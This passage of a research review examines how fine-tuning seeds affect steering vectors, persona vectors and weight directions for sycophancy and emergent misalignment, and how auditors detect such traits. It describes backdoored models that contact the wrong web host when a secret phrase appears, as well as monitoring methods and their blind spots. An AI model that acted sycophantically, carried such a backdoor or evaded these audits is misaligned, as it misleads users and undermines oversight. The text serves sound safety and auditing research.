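Changing the weights was much less effective. Keeping the weight gradient from writing along the subspace during training left misalignment at 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the restriction. Three attempts to edit finished models also failed. In one, Nadaf subtracted the part of the weight update that lay in the subspace, which was only 0.3% of the update. In another, Nadaf removed the subspace from the weights that write to the residual stream. The misalignment returned at the same injection strength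 as in the unedited model, and about 97% of the newly measured subspace lay inside the removed one. Nadaf tested the edited models using the probabilities of fixed answers, not judged conversations, and tried only one way of translating the activation subspace into weights.

The contrast between activations and weights is consistent with Soligo and colleagues' rank-1 adapter, which increased activations along the misalignment direction even though its own output had almost no component in that direction.

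Some of these directions may form very early in pretraining. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) computed persona vectors for evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous behavior at 17 points in the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B. They extracted working vectors after only 0.22% of pretraining, and vectors from early checkpoints still affected the finished chat model. But the directions changed considerably during pretraining, and the earliest vectors had a cosine of only about 0.3 with the final ones. On a two-dimensional map of the vectors, only the sycophancy vector stayed close to where it began.

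This suggests that two sycophantic fine-tunes of a base model inherit a usable direction from it. The evidence on timing comes from one pretraining run of OLMo-3 and similar results in Apertus-8B, so it does not show that a new pretraining seed would produce the same direction. That uncertainty matters less for two fine-tunes of one finished base model, because both start with whatever direction pretraining produced.

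### Fine-tuning shifts along persona vectors

A direction can exist in the base model without being the one that fine-tuning uses. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) tested the connection in *Persona Vectors*. For a persona vector v of length 1, the shift along it is

p = (mean activation after fine-tuning − mean activation before) · v.

"Persona Vectors" found that the shift in a model's activations along a trait's vector predicts how much fine-tuning changes that trait. For example, a large positive shift along the sycophancy vector would predict a more sycophantic model.

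The prediction concerns one component of the shift. If two copies have total shifts of (3, 4) and (3, −4), where the first coordinate is the component along the persona vector, both have p = 3, but the cosine between their shifts is −0.28. So two seeds can match in p and in sycophancy even if the rest of their shifts differ greatly. Drake and Eberstadt's fifth seed shifted about as far along the misalignment direction as the others but behaved differently. Nadaf also notes that negative traits moved together in Chen and colleagues' experiments, so a shift along the sycophancy vector may partly reflect some other change.

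Drake and Eberstadt made a persona vector with Chen and colleagues' method and compared it with the misalignment directions from their own fine-tunes. The cosine ranged from 0.35 to 0.55 across seeds. Adding the persona vector to the chat model produced misaligned answers. Removing it from the medical model did not reduce misalignment, but removing that model's own direction did. A persona vector can therefore be enough to produce a behavior even when a particular fine-tune relies on a different direction.

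Chen and colleagues also tried to prevent a trait by penalizing any shift along its vector during training. This failed, and they concluded that the model had learned to represent the trait "using alternative directions in the activation space". Several directions can therefore carry the same trait when training discourages the usual one. In ordinary training, different seeds may produce the same direction because it is the easiest to find from a given base model and data, even though others would work.

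A useful comparison of two sycophantic copies would measure both against the base model's sycophancy vector. One would subtract the activation shift of an honest copy trained in the same format from each sycophantic copy's shift, measure how much of each result lies along the vector, and compute the cosine between the parts that do not. If the copies match only along the vector, it may capture what they have in common. If the remaining parts also match, the copies share a change that the vector does not capture.

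## What seed variation means for steering

When adding a vector v to a model's activations makes the model sycophantic, people often conclude that v is how the model represents sycophancy. Two sycophantic copies with different vectors would then have to represent the trait differently. The conclusion rests on four premises:

1. Adding v reliably produces the trait.
2. Random vectors of the same length do not.
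3. No vector in a very different direction works as well.
4. The model uses v when it shows the trait without steering.

Steering often works only on average. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) built vectors from seven types of prompt. All seven types had the intended effect on average, but the effect varied widely between inputs and was often the opposite of the intended one. Random vectors sometimes work too, and in the experiment by Genadi and colleagues they lowered Llama's sycophancy about a third as much as the chosen direction did.

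A vector can also steer a model that does not rely on it. Drake and Eberstadt produced misaligned answers by adding a persona vector to a chat model, but removing the vector from their medical model did not reduce that model's misalignment.

The remaining premise, that no very different vector would work equally well, matters most when comparing seeds. If many vectors produce the same behavior in one model, two copies fine-tuned with different seeds can behave alike without sharing a vector.

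### The null-space argument

Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that steering vectors are never unique. A model's final output is a list of logits, one score for each possible next token. For small changes to the activations at some layer, the later layers act approximately like a matrix J, which gives the change in each logit per unit of change in each activation. Adding αv to the activations therefore changes the logits by about αJv. If v₀ is a vector for which Jv₀ = 0, then

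J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv,

so v and v + v₀ have the same effect to first order. The vectors that J maps to zero form its null space. Any multiple of v₀ would also work, so a single nonzero v₀ gives infinitely many equivalent steering vectors.

The algebra is correct, but J may have no such v₀. J has one row per vocabulary token and one column per activation entry, or about 128,000 rows and 4,096 columns for Llama-3.1-8B. A matrix with far more rows than columns usually maps only the zero vector to zero. Venkatesh and Kurapath accept that J could have full rank and rely instead on its effective rank, which ignores singular values below a cutoff. But directions below the cutoff still have weak effects, so a long enough vector along one of them will change the output.

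Some models have an exact null direction. GPT-2 subtracts the mean of the residual stream's entries before each layer's computation and before the output, so adding the same number to every entry does not affect the output. Llama and Qwen models do not subtract the mean.

Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the effective rank of J indirectly, by counting the directions in which activations from 200 prompts varied noticeably. They found about 60 in Llama and 116 to 139 in Qwen. With one activation per prompt, this count can't exceed 199 for any model. Later layers may also respond strongly to a push in a direction along which activations rarely vary. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not verify that the two null spaces coincide.

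J also depends on the prompt, and v₀ has to be null for every prompt on which the two vectors should be equivalent. Suppose the activations have two entries and J is [1 0] for one prompt and [0 1] for another. Each matrix has a null direction, but no nonzero vector is null for both. The proof avoids this problem by assuming that all prompts share one null space.

### The tests on Llama and Qwen

Venkatesh and Kurapath also tested the claim on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using five traits such as formality and agreeableness. They computed v for each trait from 50 pairs of prompts, then added random vectors v⊥ of length 1, perpendicular to v. Classifiers scored the models' answers to 100 other prompts. Venkatesh and Kurapath compared the scores for v and v + v⊥ using Cohen's d, the difference between two average scores divided by the scores' standard deviation. Its average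 size was 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen, and effects below 0.2 are usually considered negligible.

Those values are about what chance would give if the two vectors had identical effects. Two independent sets of 100 scores from the same distribution differ by a d of about 0.11 on average. However, the added vectors may have been too short to matter. Venkatesh and Kurapath did not scale v to length 1, and they do not report its length. If v had length 10, adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 would turn it by less than 6°. Two vectors that close in direction should steer alike whether or not J has a null space.

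In a separate test, they made the additions as long as v and measured the logits directly. Adding the perpendicular vector changed the logits 54% to 105% as much as v had, whereas a null vector would not have changed them. Venkatesh and Kurapath interpret the test differently, pointing out that the logits for v were closer to those for v + v⊥ than to those for a random vector of the same length. The ratio of the two distances was 0.67 to 0.73 in Qwen.

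The vectors' lengths are enough to explain that ratio. The distance from v to v + v⊥ is ‖v‖, while the distance from v to an unrelated vector of the same length is about √2‖v‖. A model that responded equally to all directions would therefore give a ratio of 1/√2, or 0.71. The ratios were lower in Llama, from 0.47 to 0.68, because v affected the logits more than the perpendicular vectors did. This is evidence that v is a special direction rather than one interchangeable with others.

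Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared two vectors for each trait, the usual difference of means and the direction in which the activations varied most. The cosines between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, yet d never exceeded about 0.25. For sentiment in Llama, the vectors were 123° apart and d was only 0.19.

In this comparison, d compares two steered models with each other, not with the unsteered model, so a small d does not show that the vectors are equivalent. Any two vectors would give a d of zero at zero strength and a small d at low strength. If vectors that point in largely opposite directions lead to the same sentiment, the simplest explanation is that neither changed it much. Venkatesh and Kurapath report that their vectors shift behavior in the intended direction, but the effect sizes for the two methods can't confirm this.

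In another test, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to noisier classifier scores for those traits. But d is a difference divided by the spread of the scores, so extra noise should make it smaller.

A more convincing experiment would compare no steering, v alone, v⊥ alone, and v + v⊥, with v⊥ scaled to the same norm as v. If v⊥ is null, adding it alone should leave the answers unchanged, and adding it to v should change them by only a small fraction of v's effect.

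### Role vectors that reduce sycophancy

There is better evidence that different vectors can have similar effects. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) compared a standard sycophancy vector, computed from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers, with vectors not built for sycophancy. These came from Lu and colleagues' published collection of character directions, and each was the difference between the model playing a role and the model acting as its usual assistant.

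In the test, a user gave an opinion on a philosophical question and the model chose between two answers, one of which matched the opinion. The table shows how steering changed the model's preference for the matching answer, measured as the difference between the two answers' log probabilities. It also shows the change, in percentage points, in how often the model chose that answer.

| Vector | Gemma 2 27B, preference | Gemma 2 27B, rate | Qwen 3 32B, preference | Qwen 3 32B, rate |
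|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard sycophancy vector, subtracted | −0.88 | −8.9 | −1.97 | −20.9 |
| Skeptic, added | −0.71 | −9.6 | −1.82 | −18.1 |
| Devil's Advocate, added | −0.52 | −8.7 | −2.27 | −16.6 |
| Judge, added | −0.56 | −9.3 | −1.70 | −4.4 |
| Random vectors, average of ten | −0.15 | +3.0 | −0.76 | −1.6 |

On average, the three role vectors reduced the preference 68% as much as the standard vector did in Gemma and 98% as much in Qwen. Yet none of them had an absolute cosine similarity above 0.17 with the standard vector.

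The Gemma result is more convincing than the Qwen result. In Gemma, random vectors had little effect, and the role vectors' effects were 2.5 to 3.8 standard deviations beyond the random average. In Qwen, the effects of random vectors varied so much that the role vectors' effects were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond the average. Part of the role vectors' effect in Qwen may therefore come from disturbing the model at all, regardless of direction.

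The small overlap with the standard vector can't easily explain the Gemma result either. The standard vector points toward sycophancy, and the role vectors' cosine similarities with it were zero or slightly positive. Adding a role vector therefore moved the activations slightly toward sycophancy along the standard direction, if at all, yet the model became less sycophantic.

Two perpendicular vectors can have the same effect through a single mechanism. Suppose a small change v in the activations changes the sycophancy score by g·v, where g is the gradient of the score. If g = (1, 1), then (1, 0) and (0, 1) both change the score by 1. More generally, k mutually perpendicular vectors can be equally effective if each has a cosine of 1/√k with g. With a hundred such vectors, each has a cosine of 0.1 with g and must be ten times as long as a vector along g to have the same effect.

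The vectors could also work through different mechanisms. One might weaken the influence of the user's opinion, while another might make the model critical of every claim. Both would score well on opinion questions, but the second would also contradict users who were right. Kelkar and colleagues tested this with eight true and eight false factual claims. Qwen answered all 16 correctly when steered with the Skeptic or Judge vector, so neither vector makes it contradict everything. The researchers caution that low cosines alone do not establish separate mechanisms.

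Cosine similarity between vectors has also been a poor predictor of their steering effects in other experiments. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) studies vectors meant to make a model acknowledge, in its written reasoning, a hint that influenced its answer. In Gemma-3 12B, a vector from one set of questions worked on other sets even though it did not align with their vectors. In Qwen-3.5 9B, vectors from different sets aligned moderately but had no effect. *Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design* reports that making correlated trait vectors perpendicular to one another barely changed the models' behavior.

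Two sycophantic copies could therefore have nearly perpendicular vectors and still respond to each other's. Testing this requires applying one copy's vector to the other copy.

### Extracting the vector again from one model

Comparing vectors from two training seeds first requires knowing how much a vector from a single model changes with the examples used to extract it.

One can estimate it from how well the individual examples agree. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) measures this by the cosine between each pair's activation difference and the average difference. Let k be the typical cosine between a single difference and the true average. If the deviations from that average are independent and spread over many dimensions, two vectors computed from separate sets of n pairs should have a cosine of about

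1 / (1 + (1/k² − 1)/n).

With k = 0.3, the expected cosine is 0.83 for 50 pairs and 0.99 for 1,000. So a cosine of 0.83 between two training seeds might come entirely from using too few examples. Sample size does not explain the cosines of 0.75 to 0.84 that Drake and Eberstadt found between seeds, though, because vectors from two halves of one model's answers agreed much better.

In *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026) used three seeds to extract steering vectors from one fixed Llama model. They built separate vectors for emotional warmth, showing understanding and asking exploratory questions, each from 100 high-scoring and 100 low-scoring replies to people seeking support. The three question-asking vectors raised the score by 0.57, 0.56 and 0.66 on a scale of 0 to 2. The vectors for each behavior kept the direction of their effects across seeds, both when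 added and when subtracted.

The extraction seed also changed the posts in the test, so even these small differences may not come from the vectors. When Ha and colleagues kept the vector and the posts fixed and changed only the decoding seed, the same score rose by 0.57, 0.45 and 0.42. Resampling the model's answers therefore changed the result at least as much as extracting the vector again.

The choice of examples had a larger effect on the angles between traits. In the original data, replies that scored high on one component often differed on the others too. Balancing the other scores changed the cosine between the warmth and understanding vectors from −0.395 to −0.124 but did not significantly change how well either vector worked. This was a single run, but it is a reason to use the same examples for both copies when comparing training seeds.

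Splitting a steering vector into parts adds another source of variation. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) trained small sparse autoencoders on activation differences to split a vector for unsafe answers into separate concepts. With a second seed, most of the same themes reappeared in Qwen2.5-7B, including hacking, explosives and refusal. But the number of usable concepts fell from seven to five at one layer and rose from five to eight at another. In a late layer of Llama-3.1-8B, only the first seed produced a component related to refusal. Hiramatsu and colleagues do not claim their method finds a uniquely correct set of parts.

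All these experiments kept the language model fixed, so they show how much a vector depends on the extraction procedure. Measuring how much it depends on the training seed requires retraining the model with different seeds.

### Steering with weights

A steering vector adds the same change at every token, whatever the text, while a weight update adds ΔWx, which depends on the input x. Another difference, described in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026), is that steering after a layer acts on the sum of the incoming residual stream x and the layer's result F(x), while fine-tuning the layer changes only F(x). Each method can therefore produce functions that the other can't.

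Contrastive weight steering looks for the trait's direction in the weights. For sycophancy, the method has four steps:

1. Use a system prompt to make a model θ₀ answer simple questions sycophantically, and a second system prompt to make it do the opposite.
2. Remove the system prompts and fine-tune θ₀ separately on each set of answers, which gives the models θ⁺ and θ⁻.
3. Compute the direction w = θ⁺ − θ⁻.
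4. Add a multiple of w to θ₀, or to another model fine-tuned from it, with a negative multiple for less sycophancy.

The subtraction is meant to remove what the two runs share. If the sycophantic run changes the weights by f + t and the other by f − t, where f comes from the format of the answers and t from the trait, then w = 2t. With LoRA, this works best if both runs start from the same A matrix. Otherwise, the two runs' format changes are nearly perpendicular (see the section on weight updates) and do not cancel in w. Their effects would still largely cancel on inputs like the training data, but not on other inputs.

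The method's developers compared weight steering with persona vectors on sycophancy tests that differed considerably from the training examples. Persona vectors were surprisingly weak, and weight steering worked better, especially at changing the content of an answer and not just its tone. The developers also trained a model on greatest-common-divisor problems in which the user suggested an answer that was always right, then tested it with suggestions that were always wrong. Weight steering again reduced the learned sycophancy more. The tasks were fairly simple, and the only check for side effects was a limited set of multiple-choice questions.

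A second seed with a new A matrix would probably give a direction nearly perpendicular to w, but this does not stop w from working, just as the perpendicular updates D and E both worked in the two-neuron network. Whether w works on θ₀ depends on w and the weights of θ₀, not on the direction another run would produce. For the same reason, w can reduce sycophancy in a copy from another seed if the copy's other layers have stayed close to those of θ₀ (see the section on model merging).

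### Testing a vector on the second copy

For activation vectors, a direct test is to extract a vector from copy 1, apply it to copy 2, and compare it with copy 2's own vector:

1. Fine-tune both copies on the same data with different seeds, and check that they behave alike.
2. Extract v₁ from copy 1 and v₂ from copy 2 using the same examples, layer and token positions.
3. Scale v₁, v₂ and a set of random vectors to the same length.
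4. Subtract each vector from copy 2's activations while it answers new prompts, and measure its sycophancy. Choose the steering strength on separate prompts.
5. Exchange the roles of the two copies and repeat.

Subtracting is better than adding here because copy 2 is already sycophantic and has little room to become more so. Let S₁, S₂ and S_R be its sycophancy scores after subtracting v₁, v₂ and the random vectors, averaged over the random vectors. The transfer score is then

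T = (S_R − S₁) / (S_R − S₂).

T is 1 if the vector from copy 1 works as well as copy 2's own vector, and 0 if it works no better than a random vector. If copy 2's own vector barely outperforms random ones, the denominator is close to zero and T is meaningless.

The cosine between v₁ and v₂ roughly predicts T. If copy 2 becomes less sycophantic in proportion to its movement along v₂ alone, T should equal the cosine. At a cosine of 0.8, the borrowed vector would have 80% of the effect, and a slightly higher strength would make up the difference. Removing v₁ from copy 2's activations works less well, because it takes away only the squared cosine, or 64%, of any component along v₂. More strength can't help there, since v₁ is already gone.

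T could be high even if the two runs wrote different directions. Both copies start from the same base model, so v₁ may work simply because both still respond to the base model's sycophancy vector, v₀. The test should therefore include v₀ and the part of v₁ perpendicular to v₀. If that part reduces sycophancy in copy 1 but not in copy 2, the first run probably wrote something specific to its seed.

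One can repeat the test with the activation shift that fine-tuning caused in copy 1 minus the shift in an honest copy. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes averaging such a shift within each prompt before averaging across prompts, so that long prompts do not dominate the average.

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports a similar exchange between models that differ by much more than a seed. It swapped vectors trained to improve mathematical reasoning among the pretrained, chat and mathematics versions of a model. On a scale where the recipient's own vectors score 1 and no steering scores 0, most swaps gave a substantial gain. If vectors still work after that much additional training, they should also work across fine-tuning seeds. However, because the baseline is no steering, some of the gain may come from a general disturbance to the model rather than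 from transfer.

Transfer is harder between models with different pretraining. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that steering along a trait's direction lowered a model's loss more reliably on its own answers than on a different model's. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) compared nine Pythia-70m models pretrained with different seeds and found that their activation coordinates differed by what looked like random rotations. McCann took vectors for sentiment and two other properties from one model and added them unchanged to the others. The vectors altered the other models' outputs 1.8 to 10 times as much as the original model's.

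McCann measured how much the outputs changed, not whether they became more positive, so this result doesn't show successful transfer. Random vectors of the same length might have caused just as much change. To show transfer, a cross-seed test has to score the trait itself.

McCann also trained tiny transformers on strings of brackets, giving them identical, frozen input and output weights but different seeds for the layers between. A vector for nesting depth transferred almost perfectly between models because the shared output weights fixed its direction. Another vector needed about four times the strength, and a third disrupted the other models. Two copies of a base model fine-tuned to be sycophantic start with the same weights, so their vectors should transfer more like the one for nesting depth, unless fine-tuning has changed the later layers a lot.

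## What seed variation means for auditing

Auditors examine a finished model for traits its developer did not intend or did not disclose. An auditor who finds a direction for sycophancy in one fine-tuned copy might make four claims about it, each of which needs different evidence about seeds.

| Claim about the direction | What the auditor has to show | Other training seeds needed |
|---|---|---|
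| It detects sycophancy in this copy | It separates sycophantic from honest answers to new prompts better than random directions do | None |
| It detects sycophancy in other models | It separates sycophantic models from honest ones that played no part in finding it | Many, for both kinds of model |
| It causes sycophancy | Changing the activations along it affects sycophancy more than random changes of the same size do | None for this copy, several for a claim about the training method |
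| Removing it removes sycophancy | Sycophancy disappears, including on new prompts, and other abilities survive | None for this copy, several for a claim about the training method |

Evidence that a direction detects a behavior is often weak evidence that it causes the behavior. For example, a direction that only tracks the word "brilliant" could detect flattery very well in every fine-tuned copy without causing any of it.

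### Reading one model's own changes

An auditor who has both the base model and the fine-tuned one can look for the effects of fine-tuning without any second run. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this with text that had nothing to do with the training data:

1. Run 10,000 samples of ordinary text through both models.
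2. At each of the first five token positions, subtract the base model's middle-layer activation from the fine-tuned model's, and average over the samples.
3. Translate each average difference into a list of tokens, for example by multiplying it by the model's output matrix.
4. Add a multiple of the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers unrelated prompts.

For a model trained on risky financial advice, the list included "stocks", "options" and "investments". When that model was steered with the difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about high-growth stocks instead.

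They then gave these results to a language model acting as an auditor, which had to work out how each of 33 models had been fine-tuned. It could also send five prompts to the base and fine-tuned models. It identified the broad purpose of the training for 91% of the models. The best auditor without access to the activation differences identified it for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

This method can work even when different seeds produce different directions, because the auditor interprets each activation difference using the model it came from. For example, two copies trained on financial advice could have perpendicular differences that both translate into words about stocks. The 33 models varied in their base model, training data and purpose. Minder and colleagues repeated each audit five times, but they reran the auditor, not the fine-tuning, so the repeats do not measure variation between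 training seeds.

Minder and colleagues also tested whether the difference affects the models' predictions. They replaced the part of each fine-tuned model's activations along the difference with the corresponding part from the base model. This made all three models tested worse at predicting their training data, and two of them better at predicting ordinary text. They conclude that the models had overfitted to whatever all their training examples had in common.

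The traces of fine-tuning can disappear. When the training data contained equal amounts of ordinary text and fine-tuning text, no auditor, on average, identified even the broad purpose of the fine-tuning. Broad chat training left little or no trace. The traces may also reveal the topic of the training data rather than the trait. If every sycophantic training answer is about a poem, the auditor may learn only that the training involved poetry. A copy of the model trained to answer honestly about the same poems would show which words come from the topic.

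### Detecting the trait in other models

A weight direction from one LoRA adapter is a poor detector for adapters with other initialization seeds. Across the 15 seeds of Ying and colleagues' brain-activity adapters, two weight updates typically had a cosine of 0.026, but the changes they made to the predictions had a correlation of 0.934. An auditor who searched the other 14 adapters for the first one's update would find almost nothing, even though they all change the predictions in nearly the same way.

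A classifier trained on many adapters might do better. In *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, Paul (2026) made 38 rank-8 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Four came from an earlier pilot, and the table describes the rest.

| Adapters | Number | How Paul made them | Seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 10 | Ordinary fine-tuning on preferred answers | Varied |
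| Harmful | 8 | DPO with preferences for harmless answers reversed | 42 |
| Unhelpful | 6 | DPO with preferences for helpful answers reversed | 42 |
| Steering-based | 10 | Calculated from activation differences, without training | Not applicable |

For each adapter, Paul measured the size of the update in every matrix, how evenly the update's strength was spread over directions, and the cosine between its strongest output directions and those of an average healthy adapter. A simple classifier trained on about 70% of the adapters perfectly separated every pair of groups in the rest (AUC 1.00).

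The classifier, trained on healthy and DPO adapters, failed completely on steering-based adapters. It gave every one of them, including four intended to make the model sycophantic, a lower score for harmful change than every DPO adapter, an AUC of 0.00. But the steering-based adapters made the model write incoherent text, so the failure may not extend to other training methods that work properly.

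The perfect scores may partly reflect the choice of seeds and training method. All the newly trained DPO adapters used seed 42, so those in the training and test sets very likely started from the same A matrix, while the healthy adapters had other seeds. A classifier could therefore separate harmful from healthy adapters partly by their starting values, and it might fail on a harmful adapter with a new seed. It could also be detecting DPO itself, because none of the healthy adapters were trained that way.

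Comparing the harmful adapters with the unhelpful ones avoids both problems, since both groups share a seed and a method. The separation was perfect too, but the test set held only five adapters. If three were harmful and two unhelpful, random scores would separate them perfectly one time in ten. The adapters within each group also differed mainly in how long they were trained, so a test adapter may have been little more than a training-set adapter trained for more or less time.

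Paul also found that the direction of greatest variation among the DPO updates separated the harmful adapters from the unhelpful ones. That result probably depends on the shared A matrix. With rank 8 and 3,072 inputs, r/d is 0.0026, so independent initializations would make even two harmful updates nearly perpendicular. The classifier might be less affected by independent initializations, because it uses output directions, which agree more closely across seeds. Giving every adapter its own seed would test this.

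Paul then compared the updates' output directions with the directions that best separated the training objectives in the activations. The largest cosine was 0.098 and the average was 0.015. Paul suggests that monitoring weights and monitoring activations would therefore rely on independent signals. However, the adapters changed only the attention heads' query and value matrices, and the outputs of these matrices do not go directly into the residual stream. These outputs have different coordinates from the residual stream, so the cosine would be low whatever the adapters had learned.

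Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, tested a backdoor detector on many more independent runs. A backdoor is a hidden behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a secret phrase. Here, the phrase made the model write code that contacted the wrong web host. Bulut fully fine-tuned Gemma 3 270M, a very small language model, with and without the backdoor. A script then listed the tokens that each weight update affected most, and a language model read the list along with a description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to do.

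The reader flagged 40 of 47 models with the backdoor and 7 of 320 clean models, each of which had its own seed and data. The false-alarm rate was therefore 2.2%, with a 95% interval of about 1% to 4.5%. Testing only a few clean models would give a much less precise estimate. A detector that wrongly flags half of all clean models would still flag none in a sample of four about 6% of the time.

Bulut's method can work across seeds because it translates each update into the base model's vocabulary instead of comparing it with a stored direction. But it flagged none of 48 LoRA adapters with the backdoor. The same reader flagged 41 of them when it was instead shown how fine-tuning had changed the model's predictions on six example tasks, a test that requires running the model.

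Sycophancy may also be harder to find this way than a backdoor that inserts one unusual word. Bulut cites an experiment in which a leading language model, given only the weights, could not tell a sycophantic model of this size from an honest one. Claude, by contrast, succeeded in all six of Kundu's attempts.

### Features that recur without causing the behavior

A direction can appear under every seed without producing the trait being audited, such as flattery. The training answers may share another habit, like opening with a greeting, that every copy of the model also learns. Removing the direction for that habit would leave the flattery intact.

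In *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, Fujisawa and Kondo (2026) used a crosscoder to compare Qwen3-4B with a version trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on the activations of two models at once. Some of its features belong mainly to one model, so researchers use it to find what fine-tuning added.

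The features specific to the fine-tuned model recurred across seeds. To test whether they mattered for mathematics, Fujisawa and Kondo removed them while the model answered 100 questions and compared the result with removing random features of matched size. They detected no difference. A test with only 100 questions could have missed a small effect, but recurrence alone was not enough to show that the features caused the behavior.

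Control runs used the base model on both sides of the crosscoder, so no differences could come from fine-tuning. When both sides received identical activations, the crosscoder produced no model-specific features. When they received different halves of the text, it produced 50 to 200 times as many as in the comparison with the fine-tuned model, and these were about as stable across seeds. A stable set of features can therefore come from a difference in the text alone.

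The seeds in this study were apparently those of the crosscoder, since Fujisawa and Kondo describe one fine-tuned model and 12 crosscoders in one of the controls. Recurrence across crosscoders shows that the method gives consistent results on one model, not that a second fine-tuning run would produce the same features. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* used artificial data with known features to show that an autoencoder can recover the right subspace under every seed while dividing it into different features each time. An auditor who saw only the features could wrongly conclude that the model had no stable structure.

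Features specific to a fine-tuned model can also be causal. In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues used a different kind of crosscoder on Qwen2.5-3B and isolated a small set of features that affected the model's ability to call external tools. The two studies differ in model, task and crosscoder, so they do not contradict each other, but they show why each feature needs its own causal test.

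A direction can also cause a trait in one copy without recurring in another. In the two-neuron network, D and E were perpendicular, but each caused the whole change in its own run. An auditor who dismissed every direction that didn't recur would miss both causes.

In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) used persona vectors to audit Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b for 53 traits. They called a trait natural if the model already showed it strongly, steerable if a vector could increase it, and intractable if neither applied. Sycophancy was steerable in both models. For "evil", gpt-oss-20b refused to write the examples needed to compute a vector, so they took one from a fine-tuned version that would write them. Adding this vector to the original model produced answers with an average evil score of up to 61.6 out of 100.

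The vector therefore worked in a model that differed from the model it came from by much more than the random seed. But Zeng and colleagues did not test random vectors of the same length, so they could not measure how much of the effect was specific to the direction. They present their findings as claims about behavior, not mechanism.

### Removing a direction and keeping everything else

Removal can fail in two ways. The trait may survive through another route, as in Nadaf's edited models, where the directions that carried misalignment formed again. Or removal may eliminate the trait by damaging the model in general, since a copy that can no longer write a coherent answer will score low on sycophancy.

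Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, examined the second problem in five open models. Some methods for keeping models safe assume that safety training changes a particular subspace of the weights. To test this assumption, they took the strongest directions in the update from safety training, then fine-tuned the safer model on mathematics problems or harmful answers.

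On its own, the part of the new update that lay in the supposed safety subspace preserved more of the effect of either kind of training than a random part did. These directions therefore seem to affect the model's behavior strongly in general. In another test, 20% of the fine-tuning data was harmful and the rest was mathematics. Removing the supposed safety directions from the update made the model less harmful, but also worse at mathematics. Removing random directions reduced harmfulness at a similar rate and reduced mathematical ability less.

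They also measured how much the main subspaces of different updates overlapped. Harmful training overlapped most with mathematics training, not with safety training. All the overlaps were above the chance level, which is

max(k₁, k₂) / d

for random subspaces with k₁ and k₂ dimensions in a space of d dimensions. Two sycophantic copies could thus overlap well above chance without sharing anything specific to sycophancy.

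Ponkshe and colleagues found that the activation subspaces of two sets of harmful prompts did not consistently overlap more with each other than with the subspace of mathematics prompts. They conclude that safe and harmful behavior cannot be separated linearly, but subspace overlap does not establish this. Suppose that harmful prompts produce the activations (1, 1) and (1, −1), while harmless prompts produce (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Both sets span the whole plane, so their subspaces overlap completely, yet the sign of the first coordinate separates them perfectly. A sycophancy direction could likewise detect sycophantic answers even if they occupy the same subspace as honest ones.

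Their results are a stronger objection to removing directions. An auditor who deletes a sycophancy direction should check that the edited model still agrees with correct claims, follows instructions and solves ordinary problems. Repeating these checks after removing a random direction instead, and then a direction computed for another trait, would show how much of any damage is specific to the sycophancy direction.

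### Why six pairs are not six samples

Four fine-tuning runs give six pairwise cosines, but these are not six independent samples, because each run appears in three of them. For example, if runs 1, 2 and 3 have cosines of 0.8 with one another and run 4 has a cosine of 0.3 with each of them, half the values are low even though only one run is unusual.

The effect on error bars can be large. Suppose that the cosine between runs s and t is

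c(s, t) = m + a(s) + a(t),

where m is the typical cosine and each run's contribution a varies independently with variance σ². In the average of the six cosines, each run's contribution has a weight of ½. The average therefore has a variance of 4 × ¼ × σ² = σ².

The usual formula for independent samples estimates the variance of the mean by dividing the variance among the six values by six. Because the values share runs, the variance among them is only 1.2σ² on average, so the formula gives 0.2σ². The true variance of the mean is five times as large, so the error bar should be about 2.2 times as long. With more runs, the number of pairs grows much faster than the amount of independent evidence. For example, 20 runs give 190 pairs.

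Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) apply the same point to comparisons with a base model in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with LoRA on function-calling examples, using four seeds that changed both the A matrix and the data order. For each model, they listed the 10,000 strongest links between features that were active together in two layers. They measured the distance between two models as the fraction of links on either list that do not appear on both.

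Any two runs of the same fine-tuning procedure were 0.034 to 0.038 apart, and every run was farther than that from the base model, at 0.057 to 0.061. So the distance between two runs is more than half of what a single comparison with the base would show.

How strong is that evidence? If fine-tuning changed the model no more than a new seed does, the base would look like a fifth run, and any of the five could be the odd one out. The chance that it would be the base is at most one in five. In general, k runs can give a p-value no lower than

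1 / (k + 1),

however large the distance. Reaching the usual 0.05 takes 19 runs. Chen and colleagues later trained 20, and the base was the odd one out again, which gives 1/21. They acknowledge that treating the base as another run is artificial, because every run starts from it.

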